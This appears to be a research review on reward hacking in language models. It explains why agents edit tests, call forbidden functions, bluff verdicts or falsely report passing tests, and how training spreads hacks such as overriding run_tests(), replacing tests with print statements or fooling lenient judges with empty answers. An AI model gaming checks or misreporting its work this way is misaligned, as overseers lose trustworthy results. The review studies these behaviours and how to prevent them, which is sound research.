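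Much of the cheating on Ozer and Nti's tasks came from the instructions. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When Ozer and Nti reran all seven models with added guidance to follow the specification, leave a contradictory test failing and report the conflict, none cheated in 280 attempts. In *AI emotions and aligned behavior*, DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to pass the tests "by any means necessary" and cheated in 83 of 100 attempts at similar easy problems.

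An impossible task is therefore a poor substitute for a very hard one. These models can easily write a palindrome checker, and they fail only because someone has altered a test. When a problem is simply beyond a model's ability, the tests are correct and don't contradict the instructions. Shortcut rates on impossible tasks measure how a model resolves a conflict between its instructions and its score, and how well it can exploit the tests.

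### Do hacks follow failures?

On the conflicting bug-fixing tasks, which are impossible, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the hack rate from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail within a run. But an agent with more submissions can also repair a failed hack, which could also contribute to the increase.

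The timing of hacks is also ambiguous. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314. The median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through a run, after a period of legitimate work, and the median first success came at 76%. Models could be turning to hacks after repeated failures, but the delay could also reflect the time it takes to find an exploit.

Roth and colleagues saw the same delay when they let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a hidden solution file and a memory of earlier games. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before the first hack. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. This looks more like a discovery that the models kept using than a response to games going badly. If bad games had prompted each hack, we would expect the models to return to honest play when a game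 went well.

Other hacks happen too early for repeated failure to explain them. An exploratory analysis in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that recent Claude models usually cheated early on impossible tasks, and that no distinctive streak of failed tests came first.

Ozer and Nti came closer to isolating the effect of failure by changing the prompt while keeping the tasks the same. Among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, the cheating rate was 68% with no added pressure and 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. With a threat of shutdown it was 67%, so the increase was not a response to pressure in general. In their planned analysis, they pooled the two kinds of pressure and found no significant effect after correcting for multiple tests. They separated the two only after seeing the results, so the finding needs to be replicated. The prompt also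 combined failure with criticism, and either could be responsible for the increase.

### A signal for work going badly

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues looked for the effect of failure inside Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can measure how far an activation points in that direction, and can shift it further that way or back.

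To find a direction in each model's activations for work that is going badly, the researchers had the model write short stories on 50 topics, including tuning an old piano, repairing a leak behind a wall and debugging a program. In some stories the work advances, and in others it keeps failing. The instructions banned emotional language and any statement of how the task was going, so the stories had to show it through events, such as a fix that breaks something else. None of the stories involved reward hacking. The researchers averaged the activations over each kind of story and subtracted the "going well" average from the "going badly" average. They also removed components that vary in neutral conversations, which hardly changed how well the direction sorted new stories.

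The resulting signal grows with the number of failures a prompt reports, then levels off after about ten. The researchers then tracked it in Qwen on impossible bug-fixing tasks, in 48 runs that cheated and 48 that did not. In the cheating runs, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's overall size, or norm, over the ten turns before the first edit to the tests. In the other runs, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The signal in the two groups diverged about five turns before that first edit.

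The signal peaked at 6.5% just after the edit, when the model was reasoning about changing files it had been told to leave alone. By the last three turns, the signal had fallen to 0.8%, near its level in runs on a solvable version of the task. In runs where the model never cheated, the signal ended at 5.6%.

Such a rise might accompany cheating without causing it, so the researchers changed the signal directly. On a task where Qwen cheated in 97% of runs, they subtracted the direction from its activations as it worked. Subtracting an amount equal to 12.5% of the norm lowered the cheating rate to 83%, and subtracting 25% lowered it to 39%. On another task, where Qwen cheated in 41% of runs, adding the direction at 25% of the norm raised the rate to 87%.

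At the 25% dose, Qwen still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy. It spent longer on honest fixes, and the runs without a hack continued until the submissions ran out. In the runs that did cheat, the median first edit to the tests came at turn 62, compared with turn 45 normally. Part of the fall in hacking from 97% to 39% may therefore be a delay, and some of the hacks might return if Qwen had more submissions.

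Larger doses stopped the cheating in a different way. The cheating rate was 10% at 37.5% of the norm and zero at 50%. But in 13 of 20 runs at the highest dose, Qwen repeatedly reported that a test had passed right after being told it had failed. In runs without a hack, Qwen mentioned the contradictory tests in 99% of its replies to rejections at the 25% dose, but in only 10% at the 50% dose. It still solved the original task in all 20 attempts, so testing it only on solvable tasks would have missed the problem.

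### Where the pattern breaks down

Even in Qwen, no particular level of the signal identifies cheating. In 73% of the runs without cheating, the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The rise within a run is more informative, but a random cheating run shows a larger rise than a random honest one only 77% of the time. The 25% dose is also about ten times larger than the natural rise, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in the signal probably account for only part of the cheating. They studied only one or two tasks per model.

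They also gave the models programming problems that could be solved honestly, along with a forbidden function that returns the answer. This is a better test of the gap hypothesis than an impossible task. After 23 failures on one problem, GPT-OSS reasoned, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". Its signal was equally high in runs where it cheated and runs where it failed honestly, and lower in runs where it solved the problem. The signal also stayed high throughout the cheating runs instead of building up before the hack. In Qwen the signal did rise before a hack, but only five runs contained one. Gemma solved all 38 of the hardest problems it was given and never used the forbidden function, as the hypothesis predicts for a model with a high *p*.

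Subtracting the "going badly" direction from GPT-OSS lowered its hack rate on one of these problems from 18.7% to 4.0%. However, one of two randomly chosen directions lowered it further, to 1 run in 146. It also made the model write about three times as much and raised its honest success rate to 60%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the effect on GPT-OSS is specific to the "going badly" direction, though it does show hacking falling as honest success rises.

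Subtracting the direction cut Gemma's hack rate from 42% to 20% on an impossible bug-fixing task, but made no significant difference on business assignments from a benchmark called CheatBench. In those assignments, a reviewer rejects all submitted work and shows the agent where to find a competitor's version. Most agents that cheated opened that file after at most one rejection. The instructions do not clearly forbid opening it, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the signal matters only when a model recognises a shortcut as a violation.

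### Desperation in Claude

Their method came from earlier work at Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations. They found that these directions influence how often the model reward hacks. They call the patterns "functional emotions", a term that does not imply that the model feels anything. The directions track whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, including a story character's, rather than a lasting mood.

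The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* describes one coding task in which Claude had to add up lists of numbers within an unrealistically short time. The desperation signal rose as its attempts failed. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used it to write a program that passed the tests but did not solve the general problem. Amplifying desperation raised the rate of reward hacking, and amplifying calm lowered it. In some runs with amplified desperation, the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so its tone would have given no warning.

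Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared the desperation direction with their own direction in Qwen. They also split their direction into a part that a mixture of 53 emotion directions can reproduce and a remainder more closely related to the state of the task. The table shows the hack rate after subtracting each direction at the 25% dose.

| Direction subtracted | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
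| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is going badly | 39% |
| Remainder of "going badly" | 70% |
| Emotional part of "going badly" | 33% |

The emotional part alone lowered cheating slightly more than the whole direction did. That part resembles a mixture of desperation, shame, frustration and feeling overwhelmed, which may be why it had a larger effect than desperation alone. Cheating also fell to 83% for nostalgia, which has no obvious connection to the task, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

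### The actual gap and the perceived gap

During a run, a model can estimate its honest success rate only from the task description, the results of its attempts so far and what it has learned about similar problems. We can therefore distinguish the *actual gap*, which *p* measures over many attempts, from the *perceived gap*, which is the model's estimate at that moment of how unlikely honest success is.

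The perceived gap can be smaller or larger than the actual one. Qwen at the highest dose had no chance of passing honestly, but it reported success and did not cheat. Something similar can happen without any interference. *Why do models task game* describes DeepSeek V4 Pro using rough calculations to persuade itself that it may have succeeded. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the account of earlier failures could widen the perceived gap while the task stayed the same. The perceived gap can also change suddenly, as when a test rejects a valid answer to one of *EVILGENIE*'s ambiguous problems. A model that reads two contradictory tests can see that it cannot pass honestly before it has failed, which may explain why some hacks come so early.

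But a model can recognise that a task is impossible and still not cheat. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's experiment reported the contradictory test in 238 of their 240 attempts and never cheated. At the 25% dose, Qwen recognised the contradiction as often as before but cheated much less. Subtracting the direction for impossibility itself lowered Qwen's hack rate only to 80%. How bad a model's prospects look seems partly separate from how soon it abandons honest work.

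If the perceived gap drives cheating, *p* will predict it well only for models that judge their own chances accurately. An overconfident model would keep making honest attempts at problems it cannot solve, and an underconfident one would cheat on problems it could solve. To test this directly, researchers could ask models to estimate their chance of success before each attempt, then compare hack rates on tasks with the same *p* but different estimates.

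## Why does reinforcement learning favour shortcuts on hard problems?

Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat whatever was rewarded, so a hack that passes the check during training becomes more common even if nobody wanted it. A harder problem lowers the expected reward of an honest attempt and gives each reward that does arrive a larger effect on what the model learns.

### One step of GRPO

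Most of the experiments on this question use GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and a checker gives each one a reward. An answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but some versions skip this step.

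Suppose one answer in eight passes and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0. The average reward is 0.125, so the passing answer has an advantage of 0.875 and each failing answer has −0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about 2.5 and −0.35. If six of the eight pass, each passing answer has an advantage of only 0.25, or 0.54 after the division. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

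The calculation doesn't depend on how an answer got its reward, so training reinforces any hack that appears in the group and scores above the group's average.

### When an honest attempt beats a bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when reinforcement learning favours honest answers over bluffs, using the earlier example of a model that judges code. When a program is buggy, bluffing by answering "correct" always earns a reward *b*. An honest attempt, which answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample, earns *r* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise.

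Take a group of *n* answers with *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* attempts. An attempt earns *pr* on average, so the group's expected average reward is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

- for a bluff, (*b* − *pr*) × (*n* − *k*)/*n*
- for an attempt, (*pr* − *b*) × *k*/*n*

In any group that contains both an attempt and a bluff, the attempt gets the higher reward if *pr* is larger than *b*. If *b* is 0.6, *r* has to be above 0.78 when *p* is 77%, and above 1.5 when *p* is 40%. The same payoffs can therefore teach a model to bluff on hard problems even if they keep it honest on easy ones.

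This comparison leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and each time training reinforces it there, the model also becomes more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs. With this effect included, an average training step makes the model more honest when

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*

Here *p̃* is the success rate, with extra weight on programs that the model still sometimes calls correct and sometimes calls buggy. Those programs get more weight because a group of answers that all give the same verdict doesn't push the model either way. The term *κ* (kappa) is how strongly the correct programs pull the model toward answering "correct". It is the strength of their push relative to that of the buggy programs, scaled by how much an update on one kind of program moves the verdict on the other.

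Kappa is large at first and shrinks as the model becomes consistently right about the correct programs. A run with *pr*/*b* a little above 1 therefore tends to move toward bluffing before it recovers. The formula is an approximation for small training steps, and it replaces the interactions between individual programs with averages.

### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simpler rule, *pr*/*b* > 1, with *p* measured before reinforcement learning began. In the logic task, the model reads a list of facts and rules and says whether a given statement follows from them. It can bluff by saying that the statement follows without giving a valid proof. If the statement does not follow, the honest answer includes a list of everything that does follow, which a program can check. The code task uses short Python functions, half of them with a planted bug. In the arithmetic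 task, the safe option is "I don't know", so the model is dishonest if it claims not to know the answers to problems it can solve.

A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible, and as surviving if it did so in at least 60%. Among the values of *pr*/*b* where all runs collapsed, the second-to-last column gives the one closest to the threshold. The last column gives the closest value where all runs survived.

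| Task and model | Starting *p* | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

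No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Most entries are based on only one or two runs, and the threshold for code could be anywhere between 0.95 and 2. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty in the two code models fell to 0% and 7% before recovering, and it was still rising when training ended.

The logic task with longer proofs gives the clearest evidence that *p* itself matters. The extra training rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and it raised *p* from 66% to 77%. Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the original and improved models on the same problems with the same rewards. The improved model survived in all three runs and the original in none. Part of the difference may come from a smaller kappa, because the extra training also made the model more reliable on statements that follow from the rules.

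### A race between improving and giving up

In two rows of the table, honest attempts survived with a ratio below 1, which is possible because *p* changes during training. A checker that rewards only valid attempts also trains the model to make better ones. Honesty can recover if *pr*/*b* passes 1 while attempts are still common, but not if bluffs replace them first, because the model then has no attempts left to improve.

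To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's *p*. At the start, the lottery and the checker give the same average reward for honest verdicts, but improving at the task doesn't raise the reward from the lottery. On the logic task with shorter proofs, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four checker runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their *p* rose from 77% to about 86%, which put the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs ended at 1% honest or less.

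The checker can help a run recover only if the run starts just below the threshold. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered, and at 0.80 none did. For the longer proofs at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted in advance that each run would have a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none of the three did. A model that starts far below the threshold stops making honest attempts before it has learned to do them well.

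One remedy is to reward honest verdicts generously at first and reduce the reward after the model has improved. In one run, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 stayed 89–99% honest after the ratio was cut to 0.95. But too high a reward for honest verdicts makes models call correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3, both code models found most of the bugs, but the share of correct programs they recognised fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. At a ratio of 2, that share hardly changed. Kappa also explains these false alarms, because the push to answer "buggy" spreads to programs that have no bug.

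The models that had collapsed into bluffing could still tell whether a statement logically follows. Before reinforcement learning, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to detect this from the model's activations on the shorter logic problems. The same classifier still achieved an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 on ten collapsed models. *p* was low because the models had difficulty producing a valid certificate, and training had turned that difficulty into a habit of giving answers that conflicted with what they still represented internally.

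### When a hack pays as much as a solution

In ordinary RLVR, a program that passes the tests earns the same reward whether it solves the problem or cheats, so *r* = *b* and the ratio *pr*/*b* is just *p*, which can't exceed 1. Once a model has sampled a hack that always works, the hack earns more reward on average than honest attempts, unless those are certain to succeed.

The harder the problem, the larger that edge. The expected advantage of a hack exceeds that of an attempt by *b*(1 − *p*), which is a tenth of the full reward when *p* is 90% and nine-tenths when *p* is 10%. If *p* stayed fixed and the algorithm didn't divide by the standard deviation, a hack would take nine times as many steps to spread from 1% to half of all answers when *p* is 90% as when it is 10%. In practice *p* often rises during training, which further shrinks the already small edge on easier problems.

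Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the equal-reward case in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. In a simplified setting with two equally valued rewards, GRPO's average update always ends up favouring the one that is easier to get, even if training starts from a model that mostly pursues the harder one. They then trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with an equal second reward for answers under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, one model answered only "1", although the correct answer is 4. Qwen3-4B solved 63% of new problems at least once in four tries when trained with a reward for correctness alone. When trained with both rewards, it solved 22%, and its answers averaged nine tokens.

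The researchers deliberately added this second reward, so it resembles a hack only in being easy to collect. A second experiment came closer to a faulty grader by rewarding any negative number, and the models learned to give negative answers almost every time. On programming tasks, models rewarded for very short running times wrote programs that exited at once. The effect also appeared in a 30-billion-parameter model, larger than those in the other training experiments discussed here.

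In practice, hacks do not always work. Suppose a hack passes with probability *f*, an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and both earn the same reward when they work. Honest attempts then earn more on average whenever *p* is greater than *f*. Difficulty therefore affects which behaviour training favours, as well as how fast the model learns it. A hack that works half the time earns less than honest work on easy problems and more on hard ones.

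Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let them rewrite the function that tests their code. In about the first ten training steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems but seldom succeeded. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests with print statements, which always pass, and this hack became their main approach. The same sequence appeared in all five runs of each model.

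Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because solving problems honestly earned too little reward. To test this, they limited how many correct answers could count toward each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the successful hack took over earlier in both models. The problems and the hack stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the effect of honest reward from other features of hard problems. Easier problems kept one of the two models from returning to hacking.

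### Scarce rewards count for more

Difficulty also affects how strongly each reward changes the model. Let *q* be the share of answers in a group that the checker accepts, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 otherwise. The average reward is then *q*, and an accepted answer beats it by 1 − *q*. In a group of eight, dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

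This is about 2.2 when the checker accepts 15% of answers and 0.54 when it accepts 75%. An accepted hack therefore moves the model about four times as far on the harder problems.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one. Some judges of this kind accept answers with no mathematical content, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The hard set contained problems the original model solved once or twice in eight tries, and the easy set contained problems it solved five to seven times.

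Lyu and colleagues found only 19 such empty answers among 174,760 responses, so they taught the model 14 patterns of this kind in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They then ran 12 pairs of experiments. Both experiments in a pair used the same judge and starting model, but one used hard problems and the other easy ones. They counted a pattern as exploited if the rate of wrong answers that used it and were accepted by the judge rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

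In 7 of the 12 pairs, the model came to exploit a pattern on the hard problems only. In the other five, it exploited none on either set, and three of those five used a judge that accepted almost none of the patterns. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19–23% of all answers on hard problems and 61–67% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage on a hard problem that it had on an easy one. The judges accepted 14.7% of the exploit attempts on each set, so they were no more lenient on hard problems.

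The two sets also contain different proportions of problems from each source. Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap in acceptance within a single source, but they did not train on single-source sets. The result is not specific to dividing by the standard deviation, because without that step an accepted exploit would still have had an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.3 to 0.4 on easy ones.

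But the formula gives a correct solution exactly the same advantage as a hack that the grader accepts. Both get a larger advantage when few attempts are rewarded, so the rarity of rewards cannot by itself explain why training favours the hack.

Part of the explanation is that these exploits sometimes fail. On average, training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the model's other answers. A pattern that passes 61% of the time, as one planted pattern did with one judge, does far better than average if the judge accepts 21% of all answers, as on the hard problems. If the judge accepts 64%, as on the easy problems, the pattern does slightly worse than average and training discourages it. Lyu and colleagues predicted more accurately which patterns the model would exploit when they took the average acceptance rate into account.

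### Which answer gets there first

The other part of the explanation is how common each kind of answer is when training starts. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) considers two answers to one problem that earn the same reward. If nothing learned on other problems interferes, the more common answer increases its lead over the rarer one. The speed is proportional to the difference between their probabilities, multiplied by 1 − *V*, where *V* is the share of all answers that pass.

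For example, suppose a model writes a hack 4% of the time on both a hard problem and an easy one. On the hard problem, it writes the correct answer only 1% of the time, so the hack starts with a lead and training widens it. On the easy problem, it writes the correct answer 60% of the time, so training widens the correct answer's lead instead, and does so about seven times as fast.

This seems to conflict with the equal-reward result, in which training ends up favouring a reliable hack from any starting point. But that calculation assumes an honest attempt has a fixed probability of success, whereas here training can raise the probability of the correct answer directly. Real training probably falls between the two. A model can memorise or learn to reproduce some solutions, but on a new hard problem it can only make an attempt that may fail.

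Most models learn from many problems at once, which favours hacks that work on all of them, such as rewriting the test function. In a simplified version of their model, Li, Pandey and Chen find that a widely accepted wrong answer tends to gain on the correct one if the checker accepts it at a higher rate than the model's answers overall. This is easier when the overall pass rate is low. They tested the effect of wide acceptance with a tiny network trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Wrong answers made up about 13% of its accepted answers at the start. This share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer passed on only one problem, but ended at 16% on average when the same wrong answer passed on all 64. Individual runs with the shared wrong answer ended between 2% and 56%, and whether hacking rose or fell overall depended on the size of the training steps.

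Hacks can also reinforce themselves once they make up much of what the checker accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show mathematically that one of the forces behind the growth of hacking is proportional to the share of accepted answers that are hacks. Hard problems raise that share even if the model hacks no more often, because fewer honest attempts pass. A second force can counteract the first if learning to give correct answers also makes the model less likely to hack, so hacking does not necessarily grow.

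### Paying less for hacks

Giving smaller rewards to answers that look like shortcuts may not discourage them on very hard problems, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the reduction. Suppose seven answers in a group fail and one shortcut earns a reward of 0.1. Its advantage after the division is about 2.5, the same as if it had earned 1, because the smaller reward also makes the standard deviation smaller. Reducing the reward works only if the group also contains an honest success to compare the shortcut with.

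Li, Woo and colleagues found that smaller rewards for negative answers only delayed the takeover in Qwen3-1.7B, even when they gave correctness nine times as much weight. The same weighting prevented a takeover in the larger Qwen3-4B. They prevented the takeover in both models by giving the second reward only for correct answers, which requires a reliable check of correctness.

Dividing by the spread of rewards can also encourage honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that, for their model on the shorter logic problems, this would move the threshold from *pr* = *b* to about *r* = *b*, so the reward for an honest verdict would need to be only slightly larger than the reward for a bluff. This is because the model nearly always succeeds on some problems. The rewards in those groups are close together, so dividing by their small spread pushes the model strongly toward the honest answer. Bottman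 and Oblomkov did not train a model this way. On harder problems, with fewer such groups, the benefit should be smaller.

### Predicting the first exploit

A model can exploit a weakness only if it produces the right kind of answer and the checker accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rates at which these two things happen and call the result *exposure*. Before one training run, the model claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed its answer in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted such claims 61% of the time. With 256 responses per training step, about 3.3 of these claims would be rewarded at each step. The judge accepted a second pattern 90% of the time, but it appeared in only 0.6% of responses, so about 1.4 would be rewarded per step. Only the first pattern increased sharply, starting at step 60.

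In 12 runs of their main experiments, the model learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the one the judge accepted most often in 6 and the one the model produced most often in only 2. Exposure also predicted the first exploit in six further runs designed so that one of those two rates would predict the wrong pattern. In four more runs the researchers blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three.

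Exposure does not fully explain the effect of difficulty. Some patterns on the easy problems had exposures of up to 9.4 rewarded responses per step and never became common, whereas on the hard problems exposures of about 2 were sometimes enough. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In six runs the model later adopted a second exploit, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first.

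These results are limited evidence about ordinary training because the patterns had to be planted. At the rates the model produced them naturally, it would have earned less than 0.03 rewards per step from any of them, and it exploited none in three runs without planted patterns. Bottman and Oblomkov likewise chose to reward bluffs, and Wu and Tang chose to let the models edit the tests. These three experiments used models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than commercial ones. A stronger model may find hacks without help, and its *p* would be higher on the same problems.

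How often a model hacks at the start of training is also a poor guide to how soon hacking becomes common when the training method varies. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and noted when hacks first made up at least half of a model's answers. Some models that hacked more at the start reached that point later than models that hacked less.

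Hacks took over sooner when the model wrote more answers per problem. One likely reason is that a larger group of answers is more likely to include a rare hack. If the model writes a hack 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 47% in a group of 64 answers and 15% in a group of 16. On a hard problem, that hack may be the only answer in the group that earns any reward.

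## Do easier problems or shorter training prevent reward hacking?

If hacks spread faster when honest rewards are scarce, developers could try to prevent them by training on easier problems or for less time. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) varied problem difficulty and training length. They used a programming task where Qwen3-4B, a small open model, learns to hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so.

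Each prompt contains a LeetCode problem and names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model writes its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version instead of the real tests. A run_tests() that does nothing therefore earns the same reward as a correct solution.

Wong and colleagues built hard, medium and easy training sets of 992 problems each. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. They trained the model on each set ten times with GRPO, changing the order of the problems each time. Each run lasted 400 steps, and in each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 16 problems.

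All ten runs on the hard set hacked, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average on the easy set. With so few runs, the difference in how many runs hacked could be due to chance (p = 0.09, Fisher's exact test), but the evidence for the delay is stronger (p < 0.001).

The way Wong and colleagues count hacked runs makes hacking look somewhat rarer on easy problems. They count a run as hacked once its successful hacks outnumber its correct answers, and models answer more easy problems correctly. They also don't count an answer as a successful hack if it replaces the tests but still solves the problem, and such answers should be more common on easy problems. These rules could add a few steps to the measured delay, but probably not 70 if hacking spreads quickly once it starts.

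### Why some runs never hacked

On the hard set, the model was solving about 35% of problems when hacking began, so honest attempts earned roughly a third of the reward that a reliable hack did. At a 49% solve rate, they would earn about half. Hacking therefore still earned more than honest attempts on the easy set, and something else must explain why four runs never hacked.

Training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced one. In an earlier version of this environment, Qwen3-4B replaced or tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its answers before training. At that rate, a run with 256 answers per step would contain an attempt every four or five steps, or about 90 in 400 steps. Four whole runs are unlikely to have contained none.

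More likely, the attempts in those runs rarely occurred on problems where training would strongly reinforce them, since a hack has little advantage when most answers already pass. Training also reinforces ordinary solutions, which contain no test function, so attempts to replace the tests may become rarer. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest that the extra correct answers limit hacking.

Part of the effect may be dilution. The hard set left out every problem that the model solved in all 16 trial attempts, while the other two sets could include them. The model learns almost nothing from such problems, so a training step on the easy set may contain fewer problems that could reinforce a hack. Training on an easy set made up only of problems the model solves about half the time would separate dilution from competition between hacks and correct solutions.

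Wong and colleagues extended the easy runs to 800 steps to see whether hacking would appear with more training. The hack rate barely changed in any run, which suggests that the models that weren't hacking had settled into solving the problems honestly. But in their setup the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls during each run, so the later steps may have had less effect than the first 400.

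Easy problems can also teach part of a hack. In a separate experiment, Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to remove every successful hack from the training updates, but four of ten runs still turned to hacking. The remaining answers included correct solutions that also replaced the tests, and training reinforced them. The model could thus learn to replace the tests on problems it could solve, then do the same where its solution failed.

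### When easier problems help less

The order of the problems matters as well as their difficulty. With the same kind of loophole, Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier when training began with the easiest problems than under many other orderings. They suggest that this ordering leaves the hard problems for later, when the model produces few correct answers to compete with any hack it has found. When the same problems were put in orders chosen to delay hacking, its takeover came 97% later on average than under four standard orderings. Wong and colleagues recommend easier data or curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easy problems, but these results suggest that curriculum learning can make hacking take over sooner.

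Easier problems may also not be enough to prevent reward hacking when the hack earns a high reward. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer patients' questions. Each question came with a suggested diagnosis that was correct half the time. Matching a physician's answer earned a reward of 1, and agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, so a model that always agreed would earn about 0.75 per question. Before training, the model answered 25% of the hard questions and 56% of the easy ones correctly, so agreeing would have earned more than its own answers on both sets.

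Easier questions still reduced this kind of hacking, but Wong and colleagues tested them only together with a monitor that flagged suspected hacks. In a third task, writing short biographies, the model hacked by inventing facts to earn points for detail. On this task, one of the monitored setups did slightly worse with easier subjects.

### Making the hack harder instead

In Roth and colleagues' text games, three of five models hacked less when the solution file was harder to reach. Those models had finished training, whereas a model still in training gets many chances to learn a difficult exploit.

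Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the answer in the prompt. In the easiest version, the prompt gave the answer directly. In the others, it gave a calculation of one to three steps that produced the answer, such as 3×3+3 in place of 12. With the direct answer, the model came close to the maximum reward within a few training steps. Each additional step in the calculation delayed this, but the model ended with a reward close to 1 in all four versions.

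Making the hack harder therefore only delayed it in this experiment. But even a three-step sum is much easier than most of the mathematics problems, and every prompt contained one, so the model didn't have to search for it. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the exploit were near the limit of the model's ability, or if the model rarely came across it.

In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues put the hint in only about a quarter of the training problems, all from a collection of olympiad questions. The model still learned to use it on those problems.

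### A few cheating examples before training

How soon hacking appears also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that contains the problem and the file that contains the test. Training rewards any answer that passes the test, while a hidden check records whether the model solved the original problem.

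Only two of the eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, hacked in about 60% of its answers by the end. It usually hacked by changing the target number to match a sum it could already do.

Khalifa and colleagues then took models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers commonly do, but about 1.2% of these (fewer than 200) were hacks, which o4-mini occasionally wrote when it couldn't find an answer.

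The fine-tuned models rarely hacked at first. In the most susceptible models, hacking became common within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B ended with hacking rates above 96%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test file, one of the methods in o4-mini's examples. But Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero after the same fine-tuning, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

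In some models, hacking took over after honest success had levelled off, which fits the gap hypothesis. Others stopped producing correct solutions they had produced before. This is harder to explain by inability, but it is consistent with a reliable hack earning more reward on average than honest attempts.

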